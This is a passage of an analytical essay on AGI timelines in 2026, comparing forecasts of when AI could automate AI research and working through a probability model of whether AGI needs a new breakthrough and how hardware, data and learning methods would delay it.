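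METR's report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. The AI Futures Project focused on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave an SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

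They calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then estimated the date of an SAR in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
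| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | 2027, if a software-only singularity is possible |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods draw on evidence from one company. The February date is also weak because the forecasters got it by discarding more than 90% of their simulations and keeping only those that matched METR's result. METR's result may mean that the surviving simulations are right, or that the model has a fault that affects all of them. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a fault but reached no firm conclusion.

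None of these methods includes a point at which progress stops until someone has a new idea. Their forecasts are good evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research if recent trends continue, but poor evidence about whether progress will reach such a point. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that reliability on real work is improving more slowly than these trends.

Other forecasters still disagree widely. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. Ege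 Erdil, who co-wrote the study of the latency wall, gives about 20%. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

### Why Dwarkesh shortened his forecast

Dwarkesh has shortened his forecast, even though he made the strongest case that models learn inefficiently. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he says AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

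He still thinks current models lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace his video editor. But he now expects AI to help remove this limitation.

His argument starts from mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. AI research has similar checks, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen or how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. The second measures the ability Dwarkesh thinks is missing, so AI researchers could use it to search for better learning methods.

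Dwarkesh also thinks AI research suits machines better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mainly wants a method that works, so trying thousands of combinations of known ideas can be very productive. His example is the transformer. Researchers knew about its main ingredient, attention, before 2017, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Dwarkesh expects automated research to produce the equivalent of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in a single year.

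One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is creating the data and tests that define success. Dwarkesh answered by citing a study he had funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better architectures did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers filtered text and generated synthetic text, which they can do without being experts in the subjects it covers. His answer is reasonable for pretraining but less convincing for later training, because he wrote in June that each professional skill requires examples from hundreds of specialists.

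His June essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives another reason for caution. He argues that AI improves fastest on tasks that are both checkable and "grindable", meaning that developers can run thousands of attempts at once in identical simulations. A program can easily check whether an online order went through, but a developer can't send a thousand agents to practise on a real shop's website. He gives this as one reason AI has been slow to learn to use computers the way people do.

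Small AI experiments can be repeated thousands of times, but frontier training runs are far too slow and expensive for that. Methods that look good in small experiments can also lose their advantage in larger ones, as Qin and colleagues found when they repeated training text. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that some important algorithms show their value only at scales nobody has yet reached. He takes the speed-up at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will automate research sooner than he had thought, but as weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it.

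Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, is more doubtful. He thinks models will be superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years, which will make it much easier to test ideas, but he doesn't expect this to make the models themselves dramatically different in nature. He expects good ideas to become more valuable because carrying them out will be so easy.

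### How often breakthroughs come

Past breakthroughs give a rough idea of how long the next one might take. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from early 2025, says that breakthroughs on the scale of transformers or reasoning models come only every few years. It estimates that reaching AGI within three or four years would require about one such breakthrough a year, probably including continual learning. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* counts only two clear changes in AI progress trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. 80,000 Hours estimates that the most fundamental advances come about once a decade.

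If breakthroughs come once every three years on average, the chance of at least one in any year is 28%. If they come once a decade, it is about 10%. But these rates count advances of any kind, and AGI might need a particular one. If a major advance comes every three years and has a 50% chance of being the right one, the chance of getting the right one in any year is about 15%.

The history of a single problem can give a much lower figure. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for more than 35 years without fully solving it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without success, or about 3% here. That is probably too low, because until recently few people worked on the problem in large language models and nobody had AI agents to help.

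Developers also need time to apply a new idea. GPT-3 came three years after the transformer, while reasoning models made large gains within about a year of o1. Two years is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for applying a new algorithm, though new hardware would take longer.

### A worked illustration

The following calculation shows how these estimates combine. Its inputs are illustrative, not a forecast.

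1. Suppose there is a 60% chance that current methods are enough for AGI, and that if they are, there is a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. This contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%.
2. In the other 40% of cases, AGI needs a breakthrough. From the end of 2026, there is a 15% chance of finding it each year, and applying it takes two years.
3. To produce AGI by the end of 2030, the breakthrough must come by the end of 2028. The chance of that is 1 − 0.85² = 28%, which contributes 0.4 × 0.28 = 11%.
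4. The total is about 53%.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the median AGI date in the cases where AGI needs a breakthrough.

| Assumption | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | Median date if AGI needs a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 53% | Spring 2033 |
| AI doubles the pace of research | 61% | Early 2031 |
| AGI needs two separate breakthroughs | 45% | Mid-2036 |
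| The yearly chance is 3% | 44% | 2051 |
| The breakthrough is hardware that takes five years to build | 42% | Spring 2036 |

Doubling the pace of research fits four years of searching into two, but developers still need two years to apply what they find. If AI halves that time as well, the total chance of AGI by 2030 rises to 67%. In the hardware case, even a design finished at the end of 2026 would not be ready until the end of 2031, so the breakthrough adds nothing to that chance. The breakthrough still leads to AGI later, with a median of 2036.

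Lowering the chance that current methods are enough from 60% to 40% reduces the total only from 53% to 45%. Two people who disagree about whether AGI needs a breakthrough can therefore have fairly similar forecasts if they agree on how fast research moves. Slower compute growth could matter just as much. If it cut the 70% to 50%, the total would fall from 53% to 41%.

The calculation treats the inputs as independent, but they're related. If AI is good enough to double the pace of research, current methods are probably more powerful than the 60% and 70% figures imply, so the true gain would be larger than eight points. A funding shortage would have the opposite effect, because researchers would have less compute both to test new ideas and to train larger models.

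### What each breakthrough would delay

The gap in **learning methods** might be the fastest to close. Researchers can test new methods on small models in hours or days, and using the best one requires no new factories. AI already does this kind of research, as the Qiushi Engine's BabyLM entry showed. Scaling up a promising method would probably take longer than finding it.

Poor data efficiency would delay some milestones more than others. An SAR might need little improvement in data efficiency, because AI research has plenty of written material and quick tests. A system that has to do every white-collar job would need much more, since it would have to learn how a particular company works. Longer inputs may not be enough, because a model can have all the right notes and still use them less well than an experienced employee would.

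**Learning from natural data** would probably take longer if it depends on new recordings, because robots can't practise in the real world faster than they can move. AI could speed up the design of learning methods and simulators, but someone would still have to build and run the robots. This would mainly delay the automation of physical work, with little effect on an SAR unless LeCun is right that models need physical experience to plan. Erdil's forecasts fit this pattern. He expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, but his median forecast for full automation is 2040.

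**New hardware** has the longest fixed delay, since engineers have to design the processor, manufacturers have to produce it and programmers have to adapt their software. AI could speed up design and programming more easily than building factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress much, because chips are already close to some physical limits. They expected gains of at most 100-fold in 15 years.

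The effect on forecasts depends on how many copies of the AI a milestone requires. A company could run an SAR even at great expense, because a few thousand copies might be enough to transform its research. Replacing most office workers would take many millions of copies at a price employers would pay. Expensive hardware could therefore put years between the first AGI and its widespread use, while delaying the first AGI much less.
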